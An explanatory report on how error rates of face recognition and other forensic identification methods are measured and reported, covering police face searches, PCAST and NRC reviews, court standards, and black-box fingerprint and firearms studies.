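# Reporting Error Rates of AI Identification Systems Used in Irreversible Decisions

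## What do AI identification systems report, and which irreversible decisions rest on them?

An AI identification system compares a sample from an unknown source, such as a photograph, a voice recording or a fingerprint, with samples from known people, and reports how alike they are. Police forces use these systems to look for suspects, and border agencies use them to check travellers against their passports. Armed forces use related software that classifies objects and people in sensor images to help choose targets. The software produces a score, a label or a ranked list. Someone then has to decide how to act on that output, and some of those decisions are irreversible.

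Face recognition is the easiest of these systems to follow from start to finish. Other biometric systems, which use a bodily trait such as a fingerprint or an iris, also rely on a score and a cut-off.

### A police face search, step by step

Suppose a shop camera records a theft, and the thief's face is visible in a few frames. An investigator picks one as the probe image, the picture of an unknown person that police submit for a search. In England and Wales, according to the Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition*, such footage may come from CCTV, phones, dashcams, doorbells or social media, and the investigator sends the image to a colleague trained in facial recognition software. The software compares the probe image with a gallery, the database of known people, which here consists of custody photographs that police take on arrest.

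*Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a review by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, divides a facial recognition algorithm into three parts. A detector finds the face in the picture, straightens it and shrinks it to a small square, often only 112 pixels wide. That is too small to show pores, single hairs, or many of the scars and moles that a human examiner would use to rule a person out. A neural network then converts the square into a list of numbers called a template. Developers train the network on large sets of labelled photographs so that pictures of the same person yield similar templates, despite changes in lighting, pose or age, and pictures of different people yield dissimilar ones.

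The third part, the comparator, measures how close two templates lie. Developers usually keep the method secret, but one option is to treat the two lists as vectors, *a* and *b*, and take the cosine of the angle between them:

*s* = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The system outputs a similarity score, which has often been rescaled. Developers choose their own scales (the National Academies mention 0 to 1, 2 to 3, and 0 to 19,000), and no standard fixes what a given score means, so a score of 0.93 does not mean there is a 93% chance that the two pictures show the same person. A low score is also ambiguous, because a badly focused picture of the right person can score as low as a sharp picture of a stranger. Forensic scientists prefer a likelihood ratio, which a raw similarity score does not provide. The ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the two samples share a source than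 if they do not.

The system repeats the comparison for every face in the gallery and sorts the results. A threshold is the similarity score above which the system returns a candidate or reports a match, so setting one can shorten the list. Criminal investigators usually don't set one, and their systems return a fixed number of the most similar faces, called the candidate list, even if the person they want is not in the gallery. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests these algorithms. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) uses a threshold of zero to denote "investigation" and any higher threshold to denote "identification".

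Investigators have a good reason to leave the threshold off. With one heavily blurred probe image and a gallery of 12 million people, two of the algorithms in a NIST test still listed the right person, whom a strict threshold would have removed. But one list had 15 strangers above the right person, and the other had 41. If the offender is not in the gallery, everyone on the list is the wrong person, and the top entry can still look very convincing. The National Academies describe a trial with two adult sisters, one in a gallery of 12 million unrelated people and the other in the probe image. Every algorithm ranked the sister first.

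A human reviewer now has to reject every wrong face. If the reviewer wrongly accepts a stranger 1% of the time and the list holds 50 strangers, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. This assumes the judgements are independent, which they may not be. The 1% figure is not pessimistic, because the most proficient reviewers in one experiment confidently matched photographs of two different people at roughly that rate, even with three months to judge 20 pairs of decent frontal pictures. A candidate list is probably harder, since the algorithm picks faces that resemble the probe image.

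The last step is from a name to an arrest. Under the procedure in the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*, the operator passes a confirmed match to an investigating officer, who reviews it again and weighs it with all the other evidence. Police practice is looser than this procedure. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects the police in England and Wales, reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know that a search result was intelligence and not evidence. In a small number of cases, officers' reliance on the results led to inappropriate action. In the United States, the Center on Privacy & Technology's *A Forensic Without the Science* found that police had treated a match as probable cause, the legal ground for an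 arrest, despite assurances that they would not.

### Verification, search and live scanning

The shop theft is a case of one-to-many search, in which the person has not claimed an identity and the system searches the whole gallery for a resemblance. One-to-one verification is simpler. A traveller at a passport gate claims an identity, and the system compares a new picture with the one in the passport. Nearly all travellers are who they say they are, and when the gate wrongly refuses one, a border officer checks the passport and the delay is short.

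Live scanning is a fast one-to-many search. A camera in a public place takes a probe image of every passer-by and compares it with a watchlist, a gallery of people wanted by the police or the courts. Few passers-by are on the list, so the system needs a threshold to avoid raising an alert for everybody. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives 0.6 as the threshold in some British police systems. Officers near the camera receive the alert and decide whether to stop the person. Some British forces also let an officer photograph someone in the street and run the picture through a phone app. This is also a one-to-many search, despite its resemblance to a passport check, because officers use it to identify people who cannot or will not give their names.

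### Four error rates

Each task can go wrong in two ways and has its own pair of error rates. The counts in this table are invented to show the numerator and denominator of each rate.

| Trial | Number of trials | Errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, two different people | 100,000 comparisons | 10 accepted | False match rate: 0.01% |
| One-to-one, the same person twice | 1,000 comparisons | 20 rejected | False non-match rate: 2% |
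| Search for a person who is not in the gallery | 1,000 searches | 30 return someone above the threshold | False positive identification rate: 3% |
| Search for a person who is in the gallery | 1,000 searches | 50 fail to return that person | False negative identification rate: 5% |

Raising the threshold makes a system accept fewer strangers but miss more true matches. As NIST notes, an operator can reduce one error only by increasing the other. So a single rate means little, because a system that rejects every comparison has a false match rate of zero but misses every true match. Testers therefore hold one rate fixed and report the other, and regulators set their limits in the same form. For example, the European Union's border system must keep its false non-match rate for faces below 1% at a false match rate of 0.05%.

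The third row of the table also shows why an algorithm's test result may have little bearing on an arrest. With the threshold at zero, every search for someone who is not in the gallery still returns candidates, so the software's own false positive identification rate is 100%. Only the reviewer and the investigator can then protect an innocent person, and a laboratory test of the algorithm measures neither. The third row also excludes cases where the reviewer overlooks the right person on the list and picks someone else, because the right person was in the gallery.

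A fifth quantity, the predictive value, is the share of reported identifications that are correct. It can differ greatly from the other four. Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* reports that an Australian police trial of live scanning produced 1.38 million scans and 292 alerts, nine of them wrong. Nine errors are 0.00065% of the scans and 3.08% of the alerts. Both figures are correct, but the second is the relevant one for a person an officer has just stopped. Neither includes wanted people who walked past without setting off an alert, because a police operation cannot count them.

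### Recognising a person and assigning a category

The systems described so far compare two samples to determine whether they come from the same person. That question has a true answer, even when no one knows it, so testers can test a system on samples whose origin is certain. Much of the software that armed forces use instead classifies objects or people, for example as a tank, an armed man or a militant. The EU's AI Act distinguishes the two tasks and uses a separate term, "biometric categorisation system", for software that assigns people to categories based on their biometric data.

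Face recognition and face classification also work differently. A recognition algorithm encodes a face as a template and compares it with others, while a classifier guesses the category directly. An error rate for one task is no guide to the other. The National Academies complain that people persistently confuse the two. Their example is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study in which commercial software classified up to 35% of African women as men. Many people cite it as evidence about face recognition, but none of the systems it tested could identify anyone. Marshalkin (2026), in *Position*, tested whether the internal representations of 14 neural networks, including several that estimate age from a face, could be used to determine if two photographs showed the same person. The age estimators fell orders of magnitude short of the standards for identification. Marshalkin works for a company that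 sells age estimation and has an interest in that result, but it fits the academies' account.

The larger difference is in what a correct answer establishes. If a search correctly names the man in the shop footage, police know who was there, but not whether he stole anything. A correct category label can leave even more unknown. Anyone can check the label "tank" by inspecting the object, but the label doesn't establish whose tank it is or whether its crew has surrendered. "Armed man" can be checked in a good image, but it fits a farmer with a rifle or a policeman as well as an enemy soldier. Whether someone is a "militant" cannot be seen, because it depends on what he has done or which group he belongs to, and on how somebody defined the term. A reported accuracy of 95% on that category may measure only how often the system agreed with the people who labelled the test data.

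### Decisions that nobody can take back

A decision is irreversible to the extent that no later act can put the person where they would have been without it. A lethal strike is wholly irreversible, while convictions and detentions are partly irreversible. A court can quash a conviction and a government can pay compensation, but neither can return the years spent in prison. A person wrongly detained can be released, but by then may have lost a job or missed a week of caring for a child.

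Even a short arrest leaves a record, because police photograph the people they arrest and add the photographs to the gallery. The British inspectors found that forces had kept custody images they should have deleted. Someone arrested by mistake can therefore remain in the gallery, and could be mistaken for somebody else in any later search.

Correction also depends on someone discovering the error. When a phone fails to recognise its owner, the owner notices immediately and types in a code. A wrongly identified suspect may not know that software played any part in the arrest. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from a seller of face comparison software, says the inspectors found that police do not always record their use of it. After a strike, the person best placed to dispute the identification is dead. An operator can learn a system's error rate from complaints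 when mistakes do little harm and come to light quickly, but needs evidence of it before using the system when mistakes are permanent or stay hidden.

A missed identification can also have irreversible consequences, for example if a camera fails to pick out a rapist who then attacks someone else. The British government makes its case for the technology largely in these terms. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, with 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including of people wanted for rape and kidnap. Preventing such harm is a serious reason to use these systems. It is also a reason to want the rates of both missed and false identifications, because weighing missed offenders against wrongly accused people requires both.

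### How much police use there is

British police ran 252,798 searches on recorded images in 2024, according to POST, against a national database of more than 16.5 million facial records. CaraComp reports that inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. Reviewers therefore received at least one face from about 215,000 searches, but these figures don't show how many of the faces belonged to the right person. When the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner reviewed Police Scotland's searches, 81 of 4,006, about 2%, had produced a positive match. The two percentages don't contradict each other, because the Scottish figure includes searches of a child abuse image database and counts confirmed leads rather than possible ones, but the gap between them shows that "returned a match" conveys little by itself.

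Live scanning is newer and growing faster. Police in England and Wales deployed it 613 times between 2015 and September 2025, 463 of them in the last two years (Jacques, 2025, *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*). By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces there were using it. The government has since paid to triple the number of camera vans, and its immigration enforcement arm plans to scan more faces at ports to find people in breach of deportation orders.

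Of 2,077 alerts that London's Metropolitan Police received in 2024–25, 2,067 were correct, and they led to 962 arrests. In Croydon the force reported one false alert from almost half a million faces, although Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* pointed out that the force had not released the full evaluation. Results like these describe one system, at one threshold, with one watchlist, in the places where police chose to put the cameras. They cannot be applied to a search of 16.5 million custody records using a blurred still from a shop, and still less to identifications on a drone operator's screen. What must an official know about a system's errors before relying on it for an arrest, a conviction or a strike?

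## What does forensic science require before an identification method is relied on?

Courts had to decide whether to rely on fingerprint, bullet and hair comparisons long before they faced the same question about software, but for most of the twentieth century they did not examine these methods closely. Under *Frye v. United States* (1923), American judges mainly asked whether a method was generally accepted in its field. The field usually consisted of people who practised the method for a living, often in police laboratories, and few of them had measured their error rates. Once one court had admitted a method, later courts could cite that decision instead of examining the method themselves.

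Bitemark comparison, in which a dentist tries to match a bruise on a victim's skin to a suspect's teeth, is probably the worst example. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025), a chapter of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* that US federal judges use, traces how courts came to accept it. A Californian court admitted bitemark evidence in 1975, and courts in 35 states had accepted it by 1992. West Virginia's supreme court was the first state supreme court to treat the method's general acceptance as beyond dispute. It relied on the Wisconsin case against Robert Lee Stinson, whom DNA evidence exonerated in 2009.

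DNA analysis did not start out much better. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by President Obama's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), recounts that people hailed the technique as infallible in the late 1980s, even though laboratories had no validated procedure for deciding whether two DNA patterns matched or for calculating how often a match would arise by chance. After a New York court ruled DNA evidence inadmissible in a 1989 case, scientists from inside and outside forensic work developed sounder methods. Lawyers could use these methods to re-examine old convictions, and some people convicted partly on other forensic evidence turned out to be innocent.

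In an internal FBI study of hairs that examiners had linked to a source under a microscope, DNA tests showed that nine of the 80 hairs, about 11%, came from someone else. The true share may be higher, because the tests used mitochondrial DNA, which different people can share. The predictive value, meaning the share of links that were correct, was therefore at most 89%. The false match rate is unknown, because the figures don't include how many hairs from different people the examiners had correctly told apart.

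Examiners also gave juries false or faulty testimony. After 2009 the FBI reopened old hair cases and found such testimony in over 90% of the first 200 it reviewed. That figure isn't an error rate for hair comparison either, since an examiner can identify the right man and still overstate the evidence. But some identifications were also wrong. Santae Trible spent 28 years in prison after FBI analysts mistook a dog's hair for his.

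### The reports of 2009 and 2016

The exonerations, together with the FBI's mistaken fingerprint identification of Brandon Mayfield after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, led Congress to ask for a review. The National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, published the review in 2009 as *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*. It concluded that nobody had rigorously shown that any forensic method other than nuclear DNA analysis could consistently connect evidence to a specific person or source.

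The council gave several reasons. Most of the methods relied on an examiner's judgement, and few studies had tested how accurate that judgement was. Examiners often knew facts about the case that could sway them. Hardly anyone had measured how common the compared features were in the population, so it was unclear how strong the evidence from a reported match was. Examiners also had no way of learning about their mistakes. An examiner who wrongly linked a bullet to a gun, for example, might see the defendant convicted and take the verdict as confirmation.

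In 2015 President Obama asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) what else scientists could do to strengthen forensic science. PCAST reviewed more than 2,000 papers and checked whether anyone had shown that each method worked. For methods that depend on an examiner's judgement, it accepted only black-box studies as proof. In these studies, testers give examiners samples whose source the testers know and count the wrong answers. There must be enough samples, and they must resemble those in real cases. The examiners must not know the answers, and nobody may change the protocol partway through.

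Besides DNA, only fingerprint comparison passed, and PCAST warned that its false positive rate was substantial and probably higher than many jurors expected. The analysis of bitemarks, hair, footwear, firearms and DNA mixtures from more than three people failed. Existing research suggested that bitemark analysis was inaccurate, but a method could also fail because nobody knew its false positive rate, which was PCAST's objection to hair analysis.

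### Valid in principle and valid in the case at hand

PCAST distinguished two kinds of validity. Foundational validity requires evidence that a method can, in principle, be repeatable and accurate, with a known error rate. Validity as applied requires evidence that the examiner used the method properly and within its tested limits in the case at hand.

A method can meet the first requirement without meeting the second. In an example from the National Academies' guide, a fingerprint examiner with good credentials uses a method that studies have shown to work, but compares a suspect's print with one that is badly smudged or incomplete. If that print is worse than those in the studies, the error rate from those studies doesn't apply to it. The real error rate may be a little higher or much higher, and the examiner's skill with clear prints can't be used to tell which.

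An expert can also go beyond what studies have tested by answering a different question. Even if studies showed that examiners can tell which make and model of gun fired a bullet, they would not show that examiners can identify the individual gun. Overstating a method's accuracy also goes beyond what was tested. In PCAST's example, if a method wrongly reports a match once in 50 times, an expert must not imply that it errs less often.

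Software must meet the same two requirements. In a New York murder case, two programs analysed a complicated DNA mixture from under the victim's fingernail. TrueAllele found no statistical support for a match with the defendant, Oral Hillary, while STRmix gave a ratio of 300,000 in favour of a match. Courts had accepted both programs in other cases. The judge excluded the STRmix result in 2016 because the local laboratory had not validated the program in-house, and Hillary was acquitted.

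The word "reliable" causes much of the confusion. Lawyers use it to mean trustworthy, and federal judges speak of "foundational reliability" where PCAST spoke of "foundational validity". Statisticians call a method reliable if it gives consistent results, whether or not they are right. Examiners often fail to meet even this weaker standard. When 39 certified bitemark specialists looked at 100 injuries and had to say whether each was a human bite, and how clear the tooth marks were, they agreed unanimously on only four. Software usually meets it, because an algorithm will normally give the same two photographs the same similarity score every time, but that score could still be misleading.

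### Why experience and easy tests are not enough

Casework conditions are the quality, quantity and type of material found in real cases. To validate a method under those conditions, testers use similar samples from people or objects whose identity they know. A thousand successful tests on two-person DNA mixtures, for example, reveal little about a program's accuracy on a five-person mixture. In a 2021 draft review of DNA software, NIST said that judging a program's accuracy in a particular case requires studies that cover that kind of case, including the amount of DNA and the number of contributors.

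Experts have often offered their experience instead. An examiner might testify to having compared 5,000 items in ten years without ever seeing such a close resemblance between items from different sources. But in casework nobody knows for certain which items came from different sources, so any mistakes the examiner made are counted as successes among the 5,000. The FBI now tries to stop its witnesses from making such claims. Two legal scholars, Brandon Garrett and Gregory Mitchell, studied 20 years of fingerprint proficiency tests and concluded that credentials and experience are often poor guides to how well an examiner performs.

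Proficiency tests are better evidence if they are hard enough. In 2005, 255 people took a commercial test on cartridge cases and none answered incorrectly. A federal judge remarked that the technique might be foolproof, or the test might have been rather elementary. The testing company's president later acknowledged that its customers favour easy tests. Some laboratories, including the Houston Forensic Science Center, now use blind tests, in which examiners don't know they are being tested.

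A second examiner's agreement is only limited evidence that an identification is correct, because the same resemblance may have misled both examiners. In fingerprint work, the second examiner often knows what the first concluded, in which case the two opinions aren't independent.

### The prosecutors' objection

The National District Attorneys Association, which represents American prosecutors, rejected PCAST's approach in November 2016. It argued that not every forensic method is a science, and that methods based on experience do not need validation studies. This argument has some merit. The committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence had said that experience alone may be a sufficient foundation for expert testimony, and courts routinely hear from experts who have never taken part in a controlled study.

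PCAST replied in January 2017 that none of its critics had identified a way to establish that such a method was valid other than testing examiners on samples of known origin. The reply seems decisive for identification, because "this bullet came from this gun" is either true or false, even if the method is called a craft. Calling it a craft doesn't remove the legal requirement of reliability either. The Supreme Court held in *Kumho Tire* (1999) that technical testimony must be reliable too, though it did not settle which factors judges should use for methods that aren't scientific.

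Other critics had a narrower and stronger complaint. They agreed that these methods need testing but thought PCAST was too strict about what counted as a test. The FBI argued that PCAST had overlooked suitable studies, and the Justice Department said in 2021 that black-box studies are not always necessary.

### What judges have to check

The US Supreme Court replaced *Frye* in the federal courts with its 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. *Daubert* gives judges a list of factors to consider, none of which is decisive by itself:

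- whether anyone has tested the method
- its known or potential error rate
- whether other scientists have reviewed it
- whether standards govern its use
- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets the requirements for expert testimony. The witness must be qualified, the testimony must help the jury and rest on sufficient facts, and the expert must have used a reliable method and applied it reliably. A 2023 amendment made explicit that the side offering the expert must show that each requirement is more likely than not met. Many judges had been letting juries weigh doubts about how an expert applied a method, which the drafting committee called a mistake.

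According to the committee's note to the amendment, forensic experts should not claim absolute certainty if their method is subjective, and the judge should receive an estimate of the method's error rate "where possible". The phrase "where possible" leaves room for methods whose error rate nobody has measured, and the passage is in the note rather than in the rule. A few judges had already gone further. In *United States v. Tibbs* (2019), a Washington, D.C., judge let a firearms examiner say only that the gun could not be excluded as the source of a cartridge case. In another case, if the examiner claimed anything stronger, the judge planned to tell the jury that the false positive rate could be as high as 1 in 46. Most courts still admit this kind of evidence, often without limits.

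The question remains open even for fingerprints. French Lee was convicted of burgling a New Jersey restaurant twice in 2018. The only evidence connecting him to the crimes was fingerprints, which a database search first linked to him. The trial judge admitted them without a hearing, citing more than a century of acceptance. In *State v. French G. Lee*, Chief Justice Rabner (2026) held for a unanimous New Jersey Supreme Court that this acceptance was not enough, given the questions raised in the 2009 and 2016 reports. The court ordered a full hearing on the reliability of the evidence and took no view of the outcome. Lee received a six-year sentence before any court in his case had tested the method, and his conviction stands pending the hearing.

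England and Wales put more of the burden on laboratories and police units. The Forensic Science Regulator, a public official with statutory powers, issued a code of practice that came into force in October 2023. Anyone doing forensic work covered by the code must validate a method for its intended use before applying it to cases. A court can take a breach into account, but a breach doesn't automatically exclude the evidence.

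Forensic laboratories had mostly worked to ISO/IEC 17025, a general standard for testing and calibration. ISO 21043, an international standard for forensic science completed in 2025, adds requirements for interpreting and reporting results. It covers the whole process, from the scene through analysis and interpretation to the final report. When interpreting their findings, examiners should consider how probable those findings are under competing explanations, such as that the suspect left the mark or that somebody else did, which is the reasoning behind the likelihood ratio.

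Compliance with a standard does not prove that a method is accurate. In 2020, three scientists who had worked on American forensic standards complained that some of the standards were "vacuous" because they required laboratories to have procedures without specifying what a good procedure is. Members of the board that wrote the standards answered that they were an improvement and could be revised.

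### Where face recognition stands

Face recognition has part of what PCAST asked for. NIST has tested many algorithms on photographs of people whose identity it knew, whereas hair examiners had no comparable evidence after decades of testifying in court. But a police search also depends on a human reviewer, whom those tests leave out, and the probe image may be far worse than the test photographs. Garvie (2023), writing in a magazine for defence lawyers, argued that nobody had established the scientific validity of the whole procedure and that its reliability in criminal investigations was unknown. If that is right, the police method lacks foundational validity, even though the algorithm may have it. Validity as applied would have to be shown separately for each probe image and each reviewer.

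According to the National Academies' guide, no court had yet admitted a face recognition result as identification evidence at trial. A New York judge wrote in 2020, in an opinion excerpted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, that experts did not agree that matches were reliable enough for that purpose. However, the blog Forensic Photoshop (2011) reproduced a news report that a California judge had allowed such evidence in the murder trial of Charles Heard. If the report is right, the guide's statement is too broad, though a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

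The more recent rulings mostly concern other questions, such as disclosure. EDRM's *Criminal Conviction Reversed After State Failed to Timely & Fully Disclose* describes an August 2025 ruling in which a Maryland appeal court reversed a conviction that carried a 15-year sentence. Prosecutors had disclosed a face search too late, though they had never meant to use the search as evidence. In a New Jersey murder case, *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), Justice Fasciale ordered the prosecution to identify the face search software and explain how police had used it. One search had ranked the defendant eighth out of ten candidates. The prosecution did not plan to mention the match at trial, so the court did not need to decide whether a jury could hear about it.

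Police and prosecutors generally treat a face match as a lead, so courts do not test its reliability under *Daubert*. *Witness-Washing* (2025), a law review article, quotes the court in *Geiger v. State* as saying that "reliability does not matter" for this technology, because the computer's identification is not itself evidence in court. That may be a fair account of the rules for a trial, but an unreliable lead can cause an arrest or a search of someone's home before any trial.

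Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reports that police investigating a murder in Ohio ran video footage through Clearview AI, a commercial face search service, which returned eight photographs, two of them of Qeyeon Tolbert. Detectives obtained a warrant, searched his home and found a gun. In January 2025 a judge suppressed the evidence from that search, and the prosecution appealed. According to the ACLU's *State of Ohio v. Qeyeon Tolbert* (2026), a brief supporting Tolbert, every page of the results carried a warning that they were only leads. The detective's warrant application mentioned neither the warning nor the software, so the judge who signed the warrant had no reason to ask about error rates.

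## How is an error rate measured, and how certain is it?

Black-box studies measure forensic examiners' error rates by scoring their answers on samples of known origin. The usual model is a fingerprint study by the FBI and Noblis, a non-profit research company. It was one of two studies that led PCAST to accept the foundational validity of fingerprint comparison.

### The FBI fingerprint study

In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) tested 169 practising examiners. Most had volunteered, and employers encouraged or required the others to take part. The examiners had a median of ten years' experience, and 83% held a professional certificate.

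The researchers prepared 744 pairs of images. Each pair consisted of a latent print, the often smudged mark that a finger leaves on an object, and a print from a known person. The two prints came from the same finger in 520 pairs and from different sources in the other 224. To make these 224 pairs hard, the researchers searched an FBI database of 58 million people for prints that resembled the latent print. Many innocent people come to an examiner's attention through the same kind of search in real cases.

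Each examiner received about 100 pairs and had several weeks to judge them. The software first showed the latent print alone, and the examiner judged whether it was good enough to identify someone, good enough only to rule someone out, or of no value. If the examiner chose no value, the software moved on to the next pair. Otherwise it showed the known print, and the examiner chose between identification, exclusion and inconclusive. Examiners could not change an answer later.

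The researchers counted an identification of prints from different people as a false positive, and an exclusion of prints from the same finger as a false negative. The false positive rate in such a study corresponds to the false match rate of a face recognition system. Examiners made six false positives in 4,083 comparisons of different people's prints where they had judged the latent print good enough for an identification. That is 0.15%, which the researchers reported as 0.1%. False negatives were much more common, at 7.5%, and 85% of the examiners made at least one. This may be partly because examiners consider a false identification the more serious mistake.

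The 0.1% is the false positive rate, the share of non-matching pairs that examiners wrongly said came from the same source. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, confused it with the predictive value when it explained that examiners were wrong once in every 1,000 times they said two prints came from the same source. In this test 0.2% of those identifications were wrong, and that figure would change with a different mix of matching and non-matching pairs.

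Five examiners made the six false positives, and no two made the same one. Ulery and colleagues inferred that a second examiner who did not know the first one's answer would probably have caught these mistakes. The Justice Department went further and suggested to PCAST that the two examiners' error rates could be multiplied, which would mean that two examiners who each err once in 1,000 comparisons would make the same mistake once in a million. PCAST objected that the two examiners' errors may not be independent.

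The false negatives in the FBI study show this. Examiners wrongly excluded 5.3% of all the matching pairs they saw. If their errors were independent, two examiners would both exclude the same matching pair about 0.3% of the time. From the actual answers, the researchers estimated a rate of 0.85%, three times as high. One pair with a badly distorted known print misled 15 of the 18 examiners who compared it.

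The FBI and Noblis ran a new version of the study in 2022 because the database had grown and might contain closer lookalikes. Searches now covered 1.28 billion fingers instead of 580 million, according to Noblis' draft instructions for participants, *Latent Print Black Box Study 2022* (2022). *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) reports that the 156 examiners wrongly identified 0.2% of the non-matching pairs and wrongly excluded 4.2% of the matching ones. These percentages include prints that examiners rejected as having no value. Calculated the same way, the earlier study's rates were about 0.1% and 5.3%. One participant made most of the false identifications in the new study, so the rate would have been less than half as high without that person.

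The other study that PCAST accepted, by the Miami-Dade police, found a much higher error rate. Its examiners made 42 false identifications in 995 conclusive comparisons of different people's prints, or 4.2%. Thirty-five of these looked like clerical errors, and without them the rate would be 0.7%. PCAST would not remove them, because testers who discard errors after seeing the results can lower the rate almost as much as they like.

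### Cartridge cases and bullets

When a gun fires, it leaves fine marks on the bullet and cartridge case. Firearms examiners compare these marks to decide whether a particular gun was used. *A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons* (Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues, 2014) tested 218 examiners for the US Department of Energy's Ames Laboratory. Each examiner received 15 sets of four cartridge cases, three from one pistol and a fourth to compare with them. The fourth came from the same pistol in five sets and from a different one in ten, but the examiners did not know these numbers. All the cases came from 25 new pistols of a single model.

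Examiners wrongly identified the gun in 22 of 2,178 different-gun comparisons, or 1.01%. They wrongly ruled it out in four of 1,090 same-gun comparisons. They answered "inconclusive" in 735 of the different-gun comparisons, about a third.

A later FBI study, *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022), gave 173 examiners more difficult samples. The bullets and cartridge cases were made of steel, which takes marks less readily than brass, and many of the guns had parts made consecutively, so their marks could be very similar. The false positive rates were 0.70% for bullets and 0.92% for cartridge cases, close to the Ames result. But "inconclusive" was now the most common answer when the samples came from different guns, given in 65% of those bullet comparisons and 51% of those cartridge case comparisons.

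### The dispute over inconclusive answers

The published false positive rates include inconclusive answers in the denominator but not the numerator. For the Ames study, this gives 22 / 2,178. A critic could instead remove inconclusive answers from both, which gives 22 / (22 + 1,421), or count them as errors, which gives (22 + 735) / 2,178. The table applies all three rules to the different-gun comparisons in both studies.

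| Study | False identifications | Inconclusive | Correct eliminations | Rate if inconclusives count as correct | Rate if left out | Rate if counted as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames, cartridge cases | 22 | 735 | 1,421 | 1.01% | 1.52% | 34.8% |
| FBI, bullets | 20 | 1,861 | 961 | 0.70% | 2.04% | 66.2% |
| FBI, cartridge cases | 26 | 1,434 | 1,375 | 0.92% | 1.86% | 51.5% |

The argument for the published rates is that "inconclusive" is sometimes the right answer. Guns don't always leave clear marks, and the Ames examiners rejected 2.3% of the known cartridge cases as unusable. An examiner who had to answer yes or no when the marks were unclear would be guessing. In *Reply to Kukucka*, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) defended an FBI handwriting study against the charge that they had treated inconclusive answers as correct. They said they had counted them neither as errors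 nor as correct answers. Their tables do keep them separate, but an inconclusive answer that stays in the denominator lowers the false positive rate exactly as much as a correct one.

PCAST preferred to leave inconclusive answers out of the error rate, because the evidence a jury hears against a defendant usually comes from a conclusive examination. It imagined a method that gives 990 inconclusive answers and ten false identifications in 1,000 tests. Reporting an error rate of 1% would be misleading, since all ten definite answers were wrong.

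The psychologists Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argued in 2020 that an inconclusive answer is an error if the marks were good enough for a definite one. They proposed that a panel of experts, or the majority of participants, should decide whether the marks were good enough. Two statisticians, Alan Dorfman and Richard Valliant, would treat all inconclusive answers as potential errors until better tests exist. The last column of the table is therefore an upper bound, and hardly anyone presents it as the real error rate.

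The objection to the panel is that it would measure agreement among examiners, who may all be wrong. Swofford, Lund and colleagues at NIST raise this objection in their review of the dispute, *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (2024). They also question whether two error rates can describe a method that allows three answers. They imagine one method that always returns "inconclusive" and another that always gives the right answer. Both have error rates of zero, but only the second is useful.

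*How to make better forensic decisions* explains the same concern using signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a signal from noise. An examiner who may answer "inconclusive" has two cut-offs instead of one and can give that answer in every case that falls between them, where mistakes are most likely. Moving the cut-offs apart lowers the number of errors without making the examiner any better at telling guns apart.

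The Ames figures give some reason to doubt that poor marks were the main cause of inconclusive answers. If they were, such answers should be about equally common in same-gun and different-gun comparisons, but examiners gave them in 1% of same-gun comparisons and 34% of different-gun comparisons. Laboratory policy explains part of the gap, because some laboratories do not let examiners rule out a gun of the right make and model on the basis of fine marks. Forty-five of the 218 examiners answered "inconclusive" to all ten different-gun sets. They may often have meant "probably not this gun", but a jury would be unlikely to understand the word that way.

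A 2023 study of 228 examiners, *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, found the same asymmetry. When examiners gave a definite answer, they were correct more than 99% of the time for both same-gun and different-gun pairs. Counting inconclusive answers as well, they correctly identified 93.4% of the same-gun pairs but correctly eliminated only 63.5% of the different-gun pairs.

Swofford and colleagues want testers to publish the full table, with one row for samples that share a source, one for samples that do not, and a column for each possible answer. This seems the best solution, because readers can calculate any of the disputed rates from the table, which also contains information the rates leave out. If a court will hear only one number about an identification, the rate that excludes inconclusive answers is more relevant, because the examiner in that case gave a definite answer.

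### Volunteers, missing answers and easy samples

Even a well-scored test can give a misleading error rate if the examiners who take it are not representative of their profession. Khan and Carriquiry (2022), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, found that every black-box study they knew of relied on volunteers. Examiners who doubt their own skill may be less likely to volunteer.

Entry requirements can make the problem worse. Khan and Carriquiry collected the CVs of 60 firearms experts who had been involved in court cases and checked them against two requirements that they attribute to the FBI firearms study: membership of the examiners' professional association and a job in a public laboratory. Only 38% met both. But the study may not have applied these requirements strictly. Monson and colleagues write that membership was not required, and 18 of the 157 participants who answered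 a question about accreditation said their laboratory had none. They accept that participants selected themselves. Of the 256 examiners who expressed interest, 173 took part.

Missing answers matter for a similar reason. In the Ames study, 284 examiners received materials and 66 never returned any answers. If those 66 were like the others, their absence would make the result less precise without pushing it up or down. But five of the examiners who replied made 20 of the 22 false identifications, in about 50 different-gun comparisons between them. If five of the missing 66 were equally bad and the other 61 made no false identifications, the overall rate would rise from 1.0% to 1.5%.

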